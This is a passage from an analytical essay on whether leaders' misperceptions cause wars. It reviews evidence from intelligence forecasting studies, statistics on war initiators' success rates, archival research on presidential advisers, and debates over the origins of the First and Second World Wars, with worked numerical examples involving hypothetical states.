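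Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. Either tendency could distort intelligence estimates. If Orla's leaders ask whether Tarn's troop movements are preparations for an attack, they may get a higher estimate of the chance of an attack than if they ask whether the movements are a routine exercise. Friedman recommends that analysts divide the probability among several explanations at once. In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Under Friedman's approach, the analysts would have estimated the probability of each use.

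The same bias may contribute to mutual optimism. If each side asks whether it will win and overestimates its chances by five percentage points, the two estimates add up to 110 per cent. With combined war costs of a fifth of the prize, as in the earlier bargaining example, that error alone would still leave room for a settlement. But leaders may make larger errors about their own armies than about Boko Haram.

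### Forecasts in real intelligence reports

Government analysts have more time than survey respondents, and colleagues check their work. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that fifteen Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. In one forecast, an analyst gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Outside experts determined what had happened.

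The analysts' average Brier score was 0.074 (lower is better). Giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that occurred, would have scored 0.240. The analysts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases, and they were underconfident, especially about harder questions and those that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts that were too vague to score, but counting these as 50 per cent guesses raised the average only to 0.097.

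Friedman's two-minute warning about overconfidence would probably have made these analysts' forecasts less accurate. Suppose an analyst gives a 75 per cent chance to events that happen 90 per cent of the time, for an average score of 0.113. If the warning persuades the analyst to say 65 per cent instead, the score worsens to 0.153. Mandel and Barnes improved the Canadian forecasts by making them more confident, for example by changing 75 per cent to 90. A government therefore has to know whether its own analysts are overconfident or underconfident before it tries to correct them.

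Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, warn against comparing scores from questions of different difficulty. Forecasting the weather is easier in Phoenix, where it seldom changes, than in St Louis. Nearly all the Canadian forecasts were for less than a year ahead, and more than half of them scored 0.01 or better, which suggests that many were easy. Mandel and Barnes had asked experts to rate the difficulty, but only after the events, when an outcome can look more predictable than it was. The follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored another 2,013 forecasts. It again found underconfidence, and no evidence that easy topics were the main reason for the analysts' success.

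An analyst can also have a good average score despite a disastrous mistake. If an analyst gives each of 100 crises a 10 per cent chance of leading to war, and one of them does, the average Brier score is 0.018, far better than the Canadian average, even if that one war is a world war. Tetlock and Mellers point out that the Brier score penalises overprediction and underprediction equally, although missing a great war is usually much worse than a false alarm.

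American judgements about whether other countries intended to build nuclear weapons were poor at first and then improved. In the online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller examines 199 of these judgements from 1957 to 1966. In the first two years, only 6 of the 14 judgements that analysts stated as certain were correct. From 1960 onwards, 29 of 31 such judgements were correct. Most of the early errors were false alarms, some of them about American allies such as Canada, Belgium and West Germany.

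Miller concludes that analysts learned from their early failures, but also considers other explanations for the improvement. President Kennedy made nuclear proliferation a higher priority after taking office in 1961, but the forecasts had already improved by 1960. American spy satellites began operating in 1959, but they mostly watched countries other than those for which the forecasts improved. Analysts also did not avoid mistakes by becoming vaguer. However, the early record contains only 43 judgements from two years, and many of the errors could come from the single mistake of expecting nuclear weapons to spread faster than they did.

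More recent American reports did worse than the Canadian ones. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner studied 99 forecasts from reports of 2012 to 2014, and Friedman describes the forecasts as overconfident in some areas, underconfident in others and poorly calibrated overall. The reports expressed uncertainty in words, so Stastny and Lehner had experienced analysts read them and estimate the probabilities they implied. By these estimates, the reports gave 24 events a 60 to 80 per cent chance, and only 8 of them happened.

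Mandel objected that the readers' own opinions had influenced their interpretations, so the study partly measured how well the readers could forecast. Stastny and Lehner replied that this influence was modest and that they had meant to test the reports as readers understood them. For 22 of the 83 forecasts that at least two people read, the readers' interpretations differed by 50 percentage points or more.

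Vague wording can mislead a leader even when the analyst's estimate is sound. According to Peter Wyden's 1979 account, American military planners gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30 per cent chance of success. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote to President Kennedy only that the plan had a "fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good. The Canadian analysts' numbers did not appear in their finished reports either, so decision-makers may not have seen these well-calibrated estimates.

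These studies are compatible with Friedman's survey if review and accountability correct overconfident first impressions. Mandel and Barnes favour this kind of explanation because the Canadian analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers. But American analysts also faced review, and their forecasts were sometimes badly calibrated. To test the explanation, researchers would need to give the same questions to similar officials with and without review.

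### Whether training lasts

The best evidence that people can learn to forecast better comes from a tournament that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, began in 2011. Five university groups competed to predict world events. The winning group, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree and randomly assigned them to different kinds of training and teamwork. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that a training session of about 45 minutes improved accuracy. The session taught people to start with how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Working in online teams also improved accuracy.

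The project put the top 2 per cent of its first-year forecasters into elite teams. In the second year, these "superforecasters" had an average Brier score equivalent to about 0.035 on Friedman's scale in the last week before questions closed, compared with 0.13 for untrained people working alone. They kept their lead over everyone else, so their first-year success was not just luck.

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found only about 3 per cent overconfidence in nearly half a million forecasts made over three years. They also found that an hour of training halved overconfidence during the following year. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent in a four-year series of tournaments.

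Friedman's officials were much more overconfident than these volunteers, but the officials answered different questions and had only one attempt. The volunteers chose which questions to answer, could revise their forecasts as news came in, and saw how their scores compared with other people's. This practice and feedback may have helped them retain what they had learned. Moore and colleagues note that the benefits of training in earlier experiments faded and carried over poorly to new tasks. Friedman surveyed each official only once, so nobody knows whether the effect of two minutes' reading would last.

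### From survey answers to decisions about war

The officials in Friedman's survey were not deciding whether to fight, and most questions were about facts they could have looked up. Friedman argues that their quick answers still matter, because first impressions influence later analysis and leaders often make important decisions without much analysis. Before invading Iraq in 2003, for example, senior members of the Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks. So overconfidence plausibly affects decisions about war, but the survey does not measure how often it does or whether the most overconfident officials are the most willing to use force.

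Suppose leaders misjudged their chances of victory as badly as officials misjudged the statements in the survey. In the earlier dispute over a port worth 100, where war would cost Orla 20, Orla's leaders would wrongly reject any offer between 37 and 70 if they put their chance of winning at 90 per cent when it was really 57.

Better calibration would prevent war in those cases, but it could cause war in others. When officials gave a statement a 10 per cent chance of being true, it was true 32 per cent of the time. If Orla's leaders put their chance of victory at 10 per cent, they would value war at −10 and accept an offer of 10. If they learned that the true chance was 32 per cent, they would value war at 12 and reject the offer. This overconfidence makes people too sure of defeat as well as victory, so correcting it favours peace only when leaders have overrated their chances.

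Most governments do not know which correction their own officials need. Mandel and Irwin (2021) note in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts. American agencies have resisted doing so partly because the results could expose analysts to excessive criticism. When Friedman gave officials their scores, every class said this kind of feedback was new to them.

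## What counts of wars and coded archives show

Few governments track how accurate their officials' forecasts are, but there is a public record of who started wars and who won them. Several scholars have used that record to estimate how often leaders go to war by mistake. They assume that leaders who start wars intend to win them, so they treat a higher rate of victory as a sign of better judgement.

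### How often the side that starts a war wins it

In 1981 the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita reported that initiators had won 42 of 58 wars between states from 1815 to 1974, or 72 per cent. He argued that if wars were unintentional, there would be no regular link between starting one and winning it. Kevin Wang and James Lee Ray found a similar rate in wars involving great powers since 1800, with initiators winning 28 of 40.

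Dan Lindley's 2003 conference paper *Is War Rational?* gives a less favourable count. Initiators won 49 of the 79 wars since 1823, or 62 per cent, but only 25 of the 47 since 1900. An earlier version of the data gave a much lower overall figure, 29 of 66, and Lindley could not yet explain the difference.

The most likely explanation is that scholars disagree about who started many wars. Lindley drew on two databases that define the initiator differently. In the Correlates of War database it is the side that first attacked in strength, while in the Militarized Interstate Disputes database it is the side that took the first military action of any kind, which makes Poland the initiator of the Second World War. The databases differ on who started 22 of the 79 wars, according to the technical appendix that Lindley and Ryan Schildkraut wrote for a later version of the study. They also differ on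 who won. By the Correlates of War coding, initiators won 49 of 79 wars, which is exactly Lindley's figure. By the other database's coding, they won 35 of 78, or 45 per cent, which is very close to 29 of 66.

The later version, Lindley and Schildkraut's 2005 manuscript *Is War Rational?*, mainly uses a third rule, under which the initiator is the state that wanted to overturn the status quo. If both sides or neither wanted that, the initiator is the side that first attacked in strength. Initiators won 55 per cent of the wars when the outcomes from the two databases are averaged, and their success rate fell sharply over time.

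| Period | Wars | Initiator won | Initiator lost | Draw or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1900 | 32 | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| 1901–1991 | 47 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| 1946–1991 (part of the row above) | 23 | 33% | 39% | 28% |

Lindley and Schildkraut conclude that miscalculation now dominates decisions to go to war, but their rule for identifying the initiator does not suit that conclusion. They count Russia as the initiator in 1904 and Egypt, Jordan and Syria as the initiators in 1967, although Japan and Israel made the first major attacks in those wars and won. A state that wants change but is attacked first did not choose when to fight, so its defeat is weaker evidence of how well it judged its chances. If the initiator is defined as the side that first attacked in strength, and the winners are taken from Correlates of War, initiators' success rate still falls after 1900, but only from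 75 to 53 per cent.

The decline also depends on which wars scholars count. Wang and Ray found that initiators of great-power wars over five centuries won 56, 52 and 53 per cent in the first three centuries, then 74 and 67 per cent in the last two. Lindley and Schildkraut's 67 per cent "loss rate" since 1945 also includes draws and wars without a clear result, which made up more than a quarter of those wars.

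Counting wars also gives a brief border war the same weight as a world war. The two world wars account for about 79 per cent of the deaths in Lindley and Schildkraut's data, and the initiators lost both. Even if most attackers judged their chances well, a few errors could have led to most of the deaths.

### Losing without misjudging

Lindley and Schildkraut treat a two-thirds success rate as a sign that leaders usually calculate well, a one-third rate as a sign that they usually do not, and a rate of one half as inconclusive. They admit that such thresholds are "in the eye of the beholder". Jervis's objection to inferring error from defeat applies to averages as well as to single wars, as a simple example shows.

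Suppose 100 states each have a dispute with a neighbour. Victory is worth 100 and defeat nothing, fighting costs 20, and the settlement on offer is worth 20. A state should then fight if its chance of winning is above 40 per cent. Twenty states have a 10 per cent chance of winning, and there are twenty more at each of 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. If every state knows its true chance, the 60 with a chance of 50 per cent or more will fight. On average 42 of them will win, which is close to Bueno de Mesquita's result. The other 18 will lose even though they made no mistake in choosing to fight.

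The success rate can fall without anyone's judgement getting worse. If the neighbours of the twenty strongest states concede without fighting, twenty of the easiest wars disappear from the record. If the settlement on offer also becomes worthless, the states with a 30 per cent chance of winning will fight too. In the last row of the table, the terms are the original ones, but every state overrates its chances by 20 percentage points.

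| Situation | Wars | Average victories for the attacker | Success rate | Wars caused by error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct estimates | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0 |
| Correct estimates, neighbours of the strongest give way | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 |
| The same, and the settlement is worthless | 60 | 30 | 50% | 0 |
| Chances overrated by 20 points, nobody gives way | 80 | 48 | 60% | 20 |

A 60 per cent success rate could therefore mean that leaders made no errors or that errors caused a quarter of the wars. The outcome of a particular war also does not show whether error caused it. In the last row, attackers win 6 of the 20 wars caused by error, and 18 of their 32 defeats are in wars that were sensible gambles.

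Lindley and Schildkraut reply that luck should not favour defenders over attackers, and that it would be odd to blame worsening luck for a long decline in attackers' success. This is a good answer to the claim that attackers were simply unlucky. In the example, however, luck stays the same and attackers win less often because the disputes that reach war have changed. A list of wars cannot show whether this happened, because it leaves out the crises that ended peacefully.

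Lindley and Schildkraut also consider leaders who fight without expecting to win. Many historians think that President Anwar Sadat of Egypt knew he could not defeat Israel militarily in 1973 and hoped that a war would bring enough international pressure to recover lost territory. They answer that Sadat would still have preferred to win. No doubt he would have, but only a false expectation of victory would be a misperception.

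In *APSA Remarks on "Is War Rational?"* (2001), Lindley warned against arguing that only losers miscalculate. Data on battles showed that defenders often lost to weaker attackers. If wars are as hard to predict as battles, their results are a poor guide to how well leaders judged their chances.

Lindley and Schildkraut measured each side's share of the combined population, industry and military resources. Initiators with at least a three-to-one advantage won 62 per cent of their wars, and other initiators won about half. Even leaders who knew these material figures perfectly would have had only a rough idea of their chances.

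### Long wars and unexpected enemies

A long war should surprise a leader who expected a quick victory. Lindley found that wars lasted 268 days on average when the initiator won and 608 when it lost. With the later coding, Lindley and Schildkraut found a smaller gap. Wars that initiators lost were 27 to 61 per cent longer than wars they won, depending on the database, and initiators suffered three to four times as many deaths in them.

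These figures do not show what any leader expected. They fit the view that leaders start wars expecting them to be short, with few losses. But leaders who judged their odds correctly could produce the same pattern if successful attacks tend to win quickly and failed ones tend to become long wars.

Other states also have more time to join a long war, and their arrival may prolong it further. Wars that outsiders joined after the first day lasted 831 days on average, and the rest lasted 321. Initiators won about 61 per cent of the wars that no outsiders joined and 37 per cent of those that outsiders did join. They won two of the nine wars in which outsiders joined the defender, whether or not others joined the initiator.

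Lindley and Schildkraut take this as evidence that attackers overlook the help their victims may receive, which Levy also thought one of the most dangerous errors. But such help arrived in only 9 of the 79 wars. Attackers who put the chance of it at one in nine each time would have been well calibrated and still suffered these defeats. Scott Gartner and Randolph Siverson argue that attackers are generally good at choosing victims whom nobody will rescue. That would explain why rescue is rare, and would make the few cases where it happened a misleading sample of attackers' judgement.

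### Counting the mistakes themselves

A scholar can study each war and decide whether its leaders miscalculated, rather than infer errors from defeats. The largest recent attempt, which Richard Ned Lebow describes in the introduction to *Why Nations Still Fight* (2025), covers 88 uses of force between states since 1945, including interventions that governments did not call wars. Lebow finds miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of these cases.

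Lebow thinks that leaders often had the information they needed but ignored it. Many failed to work out the likely costs and gains, planned only for the opening stage, or had no alternative if the first plan failed. In Fearon's account, by contrast, rational leaders disagree because they lack information. If Lebow is right, letting governments inspect each other's armies would prevent fewer wars than the theory of private information suggests, because leaders would disregard what the inspectors found.

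Lebow also separates military victory from political success. In his earlier study of wars involving rising and great powers since 1648, initiators won about half of their wars militarily but achieved their political goals in only about a quarter. A government can correctly predict that it will win a war but misjudge what victory will bring, and counting victories alone does not reveal that error.

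But Lebow's figure of three-quarters is based on his own judgements. He publishes an explanation for each, so readers can challenge them, but he already knew how the wars had ended, which makes it hard to reconstruct a reasonable forecast. He also treats the belief that force would achieve a political goal as a possible miscalculation, and such a broad definition makes it more likely that every failed war will contain at least one.

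The study has no comparison group either. Lebow acknowledges that miscalculation can also keep the peace, for instance when leaders overrate an adversary, but he examines only cases that ended in force. His figure therefore doesn't establish whether war is more common when leaders miscalculate. Suppose 20 of 100 crises led to war, and leaders miscalculated in 15 of those 20. If they also miscalculated in 60 of the 80 peaceful crises, war followed 20 per cent of crises with a miscalculation and 20 per cent of those without. If they miscalculated in only 20 of the 80, the shares were 43 per cent and 8 per cent.

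### What leaders and advisers said at the time

Archives help researchers avoid hindsight because they record what officials said before anyone knew the result. Jost and colleagues' study of presidential meetings is the largest of this kind. They divided the records into 104,504 contributions by 1,134 people. About 29 per cent of the meetings were formal meetings of the National Security Council, and the rest were informal talks between presidents and their advisers.

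To measure how hawkish each person was, the researchers used surveys from the Cold War in which members of the American foreign policy elite answered fifteen questions on topics such as using force to contain communism. They trained a statistical model to predict those answers from details like education, party, decade of birth and combat experience, then applied it to the people in the meetings. The model's estimates, where higher means more hawkish, were 0.72 for Admiral Arthur Radford, President Eisenhower's chief military adviser, and 0.38 for Eisenhower.

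This method scores advisers by their backgrounds, so it doesn't label them hawks because of what they recommended. But it gives two people with the same background the same score, however much they disagreed. Jost and colleagues found that advisers gave information and recommendations in line with their estimated views, and they explain the link between hawkish advisers and conflictual decisions this way. The link held after they accounted for several ways presidents might choose advisers who agreed with them.

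To find out how often the hawks were wrong, researchers would also have to compare the advisers' claims about an adversary with evidence later found in its archives.

Robert Schub's *Informing the Leader* (2022) uses automated text analysis of thousands of American documents from Cold War crises to measure how certain advisers sounded. It finds that an official's department affected both the subject and the confidence of the advice. Diplomats said more about political questions, such as an adversary's aims, and expressed more uncertainty than defence officials, who said more about military questions. A president who heard mostly from the Pentagon might therefore become too confident about a war even if every adviser's confidence was justified, because the political questions, which are the most uncertain, would hardly come up.

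Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) compares the evidence that leaders and intelligence services used to judge an adversary's intentions in three periods: Britain facing Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and the United States facing the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and during Reagan's second term. Yarhi-Milo traced the reasons each group gave for its conclusions. Leaders relied heavily on personal impressions, especially from meetings with their counterparts, and on evidence that fit what they already believed. Intelligence services paid more attention to the adversary's military capabilities.

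Each habit can mislead, because a skilled liar can make a good impression in a meeting and analysts who infer intentions from weapons may forget that frightened states arm too. Yarhi-Milo's finding also suggests that better intelligence reports can help only so much, since a leader who trusts a personal impression may give them little weight. Three periods in two countries are too few to show how common these habits are, but unlike a list of wars, they include rivalries that ended peacefully.

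### Whether most decisions are rational

In *How States Think* (2023), John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato argue that states are rational most of the time, including when they decide on war. This seems to contradict Lebow's conclusion. They count a decision as rational, whether or not the policy succeeds, if it rests on a credible theory of how international politics works and comes out of a real debate among the people responsible. A credible theory has realistic assumptions, a coherent logic and some evidence in its favour.

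They reject the usual definition of rationality as choosing the option with the highest expected value. They think leaders face too much uncertainty to attach meaningful probabilities to the possible results, and so have to rely on theories. Friedman's survey gives this view some support, because it shows that officials often estimate probabilities poorly. But the Canadian intelligence forecasts were accurate enough to show that careful analysts can sometimes give useful probabilities, at least for questions less than a year ahead.

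Mearsheimer and Rosato test their claim that states are rational "most of the time" on ten decisions that other scholars had called irrational, including Germany's in 1914 and Japan's in 1941, and judge all ten rational. They also describe four decisions that fail their test, including the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Choosing decisions that scholars had already criticised makes the test harder to pass, but the sample isn't representative, so "most of the time" remains a judgement about history that no count supports.

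The requirement for debate may also be too easy to meet. In *Explaining the Irrationality of War*, Mann describes how the Roman Senate discussed decisions for war at length, but argued about the expected profits and ignored the lives that would be lost. The arguments often stemmed from rivalries between politicians. In Lindley's account of 1941, Japan's leaders claimed to reconsider their policy from scratch, although the army would not discuss leaving China. Both groups debated at length but left out something that might have changed the decision.

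Leaders can debate fully, rely on a credible theory, and still hold a false belief. Lebow counts errors that appear once the facts are known, whereas Mearsheimer and Rosato assess how leaders reached their decisions. Both assessments could therefore be right about the same war. Lebow thinks reformers focus too much on decision-making procedures and too little on policymakers' prior assumptions.

For example, the leaders of Orla who neglected Tarn's fear might have cited historical cases for their view and heard every objection before they attacked. Their decision could pass Mearsheimer and Rosato's test even though a correct belief about Tarn would have prevented the war.

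## Whether correct beliefs would have prevented the two world wars

Scholars took their two main models of war by misperception from the world wars. The spiral model, in which frightened states mistake each other for aggressors, is based on the First World War, and the deterrence model, in which an aggressor underrates the defenders' resolve, is based on the Second. Jervis thinks neither model fits the war that inspired it very well. We can see why by asking, for each false belief, whether correcting it would have prevented the war.

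The crisis of 1914 began on 28 June, when an assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. The Austrian government blamed Serbia and, with secret German support, sent it an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on the 28th. Russia mobilised to protect Serbia. Germany then attacked Russia's ally France through Belgium. Britain, which had an understanding with France and Russia (the Entente) but no formal alliance, entered the war on 4 August.

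### German hopes that Britain would stay out

On 26 July 1914 the German foreign secretary, Jagow, said "we are sure of England's neutrality". During the war the Kaiser complained that nobody had told him beforehand that Britain would fight. Many people in Britain blamed their foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey. David Lloyd George, who had sat in the cabinet with him, later wrote that a timely warning would have led Germany to change its plans.

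In *Sir Edward Grey, Germany, and the Origins of the First World War*, Mombauer (2016) answers that Germany had plenty of warnings. Britain had made its solidarity with France clear as early as 1912. The German ambassador in London, Prince Lichnowsky, repeated the point so often that in February 1914 Jagow asked him to be more optimistic. On 9 July Grey told Lichnowsky that Britain would never side with the aggressor in a continental war, although he did not threaten that Britain would fight.

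Fearon explains why German leaders discounted what they heard. When Lichnowsky began reporting on 26 July that Britain might join in, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg told an aide that Britain and France might promise to support Russia only to keep its friendship. He thought they might take German talk of mobilisation for a bluff and answer with a bluff of their own. Bethmann also hid how strongly Germany backed Austria, because revealing it would have made Germany look like the aggressor, and he might have lost the support of the Social Democrats at home and turned British opinion against him. He therefore avoided asking directly what Britain would do, and pretended to go along with Grey's proposal for a conference. As a result, Grey may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time Germany and Austria would have found it harder to back down.

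Even an excellent forecaster in Berlin would have struggled to predict whether Britain would fight, because the British cabinet had not decided. Grey recalled that the cabinet could give no pledge to anybody until Germany was about to violate Belgian neutrality. The correct belief in mid-July was therefore that Britain would probably fight, and Germany's own war plan, which required invading Belgium, helped bring Britain into the war.

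Jervis thinks the Germans would probably have gone to war even if they had known they would have to fight Russia, France and Britain together. Mombauer agrees that they would have preferred Britain to be neutral but were going ahead regardless. There is some evidence against this view. In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), a debate with Jervis and others about who was responsible for the war, the historian Marc Trachtenberg accepts that Germany showed no real interest in a political solution until the very end of the crisis. Grey's stronger warning came at about the same time, so an earlier one might have had some effect. But Russia was preparing for war in the same few days, so we cannot tell from the timing whether the warning or Russia's preparations made German leaders hesitate.

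### What each side thought the other wanted

In 1907 Eyre Crowe of the British Foreign Office wrote a memorandum on Germany's intentions, and Thomas Sanderson wrote a rebuttal. Jervis says we still cannot be sure whether the view that guided British policy was correct. If it was wrong, he thinks the error mattered more than Germany's hopes of British neutrality, because a friendlier policy might have satisfied Germany. But even if Germany did not want to dominate Europe, it was powerful, restless and paranoid, and Britain could not safely let it win another European war.

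Some British officials understood German fears quite well. In March 1914 the ambassador in St Petersburg, Sir George Buchanan, reported that German dominance would be nearly over once Russia finished enlarging its army in 1917, and that Germany might be tempted to start a war before then. He had identified the motive that many historians now give for German policy. But he advised Britain to commit itself to helping Russia, which was unlikely to calm the Germans.

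That spring Britain held secret naval talks with Russia, and the German government learned of them from a spy in the Russian embassy in London. British-German relations had improved during 1913, but Mombauer writes that the news destroyed what little trust Bethmann had in Grey. In this case, accurate intelligence made Germany more afraid.

Because it is hard to recover what leaders privately thought, a group of political scientists in the 1960s tried to measure it using content analysis, which involved counting and rating the language of diplomatic documents. Holsti, Brody and North assumed that heads of state, like everyone else, know the social world only through their own nervous systems. They therefore measured leaders' emotional responses to other countries as evidence. According to Jervis, their analysis of internal memoranda from 1914 found pessimism about the coming war, whereas most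 accounts describe optimism.

Jervis adds that the method has problems. Almost no Serbian documents were available, and counting gloomy phrases cannot show whether an official expects defeat, wants a larger army or is preparing an excuse. Grey and Bethmann both made famous gloomy predictions, and Jervis is not sure that either man's words reflected his considered judgement.

*Hostility in Diplomatic Communications* (McClure, Zinnes and Zinnes, 1967) presents a mathematical model of the messages that six countries exchanged in the 38 days before the war. In the model, the hostility a leader perceives depends only on the hostility that leader perceived just before and on the latest hostile messages. This process could describe a spiral, but a leader who correctly noticed a growing threat would also report more hostility each day, so a model of this kind cannot show that anyone was mistaken.

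More direct evidence of distortion comes from how each side reported the other's statements. Winter (2003), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, describes studies of British and German newspapers and diplomatic papers from 1914. Each side exaggerated the concern with power in the other's statements and played it down in its own, and the gap widened as the crisis went on. Winter found a contrasting pattern in American and Soviet newspapers during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended peacefully. We would expect this difference if distortion makes war more likely, but two crises are too few to show that it does.

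### Whether Germany wanted the war

In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany bore the main responsibility for the First World War. In his account, its leaders faced unrest at home, expected their position to worsen, and wanted to fight before Russia finished rearming. If he is right, correcting their view of rival powers in July 1914 would have changed little, because misperception had not led them into the crisis.

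Trachtenberg thinks that Fischer read too much into his documents, and that Russian and French leaders were also thinking about fighting before the balance turned against them. The political scientist Dale Copeland replies that Germany preferred a continental war even to a local victory over Serbia, whereas France and Russia mobilised only because they correctly believed that war was days away. The historian Stephen Schuker largely agrees with Copeland but doubts that Germany's fears had much basis, since its leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. Jervis, who introduces the debate, finds the fears reasonable.

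If Schuker is right, an error did lie behind the war, but it was about what would happen to Germany if it waited. Some Germans thought waiting was the better policy. Herwig (2011), in *“Military Doomsday Machine”?*, quotes the banker Max Warburg, who told the Kaiser a week before the assassination that Germany "becomes stronger with every year of peace". Warburg was well placed to judge the economy, but his view did not prevail.

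Herwig argues that in each capital a group of at most about a dozen people chose war after weighing the options, mainly because they feared that their country would otherwise cease to be a great power. He rejects the old idea that the nations slid into war. Yet he also notes that both the Kaiser and the tsar refused war during the crisis until their advisers persuaded them otherwise. Levy concludes from his analysis of the July crisis that leaders' interests, the alliances and each state's domestic problems already made war likely at the time of the assassination. Leaders had a little room to manoeuvre, and less as the crisis went on.

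### Faith in the offensive

In *The Cult of the Offensive*, Van Evera (1984) traces much of the 1914 crisis to the false belief that attackers had the advantage in modern war. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened the defender, and the American Civil War and the Russo-Japanese War had already provided evidence of this.

The French general Ferdinand Foch thought he had proved mathematically that better guns favoured the attack. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone can fire ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. But in both cases the attackers fire only twice as many bullets as the defenders. Foch also ignored that defenders can fire from a trench, while attackers have to cross open ground.

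This belief made Russia's growth more frightening, since Germans doubted they could hold off a stronger Russian army by staying on the defensive. It also gave every army a reason to mobilise before its rivals did. Germany's plan required its troops to seize the Belgian city of Liège as soon as mobilisation began, before the Belgians could prepare their defences, so for Germany mobilising meant attacking. German commanders kept the Liège operation secret even from Bethmann. British leaders did not know that German mobilisation meant war, so they did not realise that keeping the peace required them to stop Russia from mobilising first.

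Van Evera argues that if European leaders had understood how strong the defence was, Germany could have let Russia arm, and each state could have waited longer before mobilising. The quarrel between Austria and Serbia would then probably have been "a minor and soon-forgotten disturbance". He thinks this holds whether or not Fischer was right about German aims, because faith in the offensive encouraged both German expansion and everyone's fears.

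Jervis is less confident. He agrees that the supposed advantage of striking first made war hard to avoid once the crisis was severe. But Germany feared the future only partly because it believed in the offensive, so it might have fought a preventive war anyway. Fearon points out that the same governments had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914, and that they did not worry about striking first until late in the crisis. In his view, the belief narrowed the bargaining range, so a few costly signals of resolve were enough to commit both sides to war.

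Van Evera's counterfactual also depends on when the leaders change their minds. By July 1914 Germany had no plan for mobilising without attacking, and its army could hardly have written one in a week. The leaders would have had to correct their beliefs years earlier, which would have altered war plans and alliances across Europe. The effect is therefore much harder to predict than that of a better estimate of British intentions. Correct beliefs might also have given Germany a better way to fight, since Van Evera thinks a plan for war only in the east would have served German interests better and might have kept western Europe out of the war.

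### Misjudging the rival and misjudging the war

Jervis suspects that the errors about intentions in July 1914, "although fascinating, were not crucial". But he thinks that leaders might well have held back if they had known that the fighting would last for four punishing years. The rulers of Germany, Austria and Russia might still have bluffed or tried to fight a limited war, but they would have made concessions rather than join a general one. The same was probably true of the leaders of Britain and France. Jervis concludes that, in at least this sense, misperception caused the First World War.

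His two judgements are consistent because errors about a rival and errors about the cost of war have different effects. Leaders who correct a mistake about what a rival wants or will do may find war either less attractive or more urgent, whereas learning that a war will cost more than they thought makes it less attractive to every leader who cares about the cost.

A high enough cost can even prevent a preventive war. In the earlier example of such a war, the prize was worth 1 in each of two periods, and attacking at once was worth 1.8 to Orla, minus 0.1 for the cost of war. Suppose peace would give Orla the whole prize in the first period and Tarn the whole prize in the second. Peace would then be worth 1 to Orla and attacking 1.7, so Orla would attack. But if the true cost of war to Orla were more than 0.8, attacking would be worth less than 1, and Orla would do better to accept its decline,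 even if it did not trust Tarn at all.

How much this explains about 1914 depends on how damaging leaders expected the war to be. Jervis writes that all the participants thought it would be short. Morgan-Owen (2025) reports in *Imagined War* that historians have recently overturned the idea that military and political elites held a "short war illusion". According to 1914-1918-Online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, Alfred von Schlieffen, who designed the German plan, was convinced that Germany could defeat France in a few weeks. But German military leaders disagreed about whether a short war was possible, and Schlieffen's successor, Moltke, had doubts. Herwig thinks most general staffs planned for a short war, but most planners feared a long one.

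Suppose that a short war would cost Orla 0.1 and a long one 2. If Orla's leaders put the chance of a long war at 30 per cent, they expect a cost of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 2, or 0.67. That is below the limit of 0.8, so they attack. At 40 per cent the expected cost is 0.86, and they hold back. They would also hold back if they knew that the war would be long, but their estimate of 30 per cent may have been reasonable. If so, telling them the outcome would give them knowledge that no adviser could have had, rather than correct a mistake in their reasoning.

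Jervis's counterfactual therefore shows more about how much the war's cost mattered than about how good anyone's judgement was. A good adviser in 1914 could not have been certain of four years of slaughter, but could have used the evidence of recent wars to argue that a long war was likely. In the example, moving the estimate by ten percentage points is enough to keep the peace. Herwig finds that decision-makers did not discuss the financial cost of the war in any capital, so there was at least room for such advice. It would not have persuaded everyone. On 4 August the Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, said that even if Germany went under as a result, "still it was beautiful".

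### What each side got wrong before 1939

British and French leaders tried to appease Hitler with concessions. In Jervis's view they completely misread him. Their critics saw that he was dangerous but failed to see that only a war could stop him. Hitler also misjudged Britain. In the summer of 1939 he doubted that it would fight, and in the spring of 1940 he expected it to make peace. The second error may have been less foolish than it looks, since the British cabinet spent two days debating whether to open talks with Germany while France was falling.

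British appeasement in the 1930s drew partly on the lessons of the previous war. Leaders believed that German hostility came largely from a fear of encirclement, a belief Jervis attributes partly to what they had learned from 1914. He calls this a rare case of a government recognising that a rival might be afraid of it. Such empathy might have helped in an earlier crisis, but it was a mistake with Hitler.

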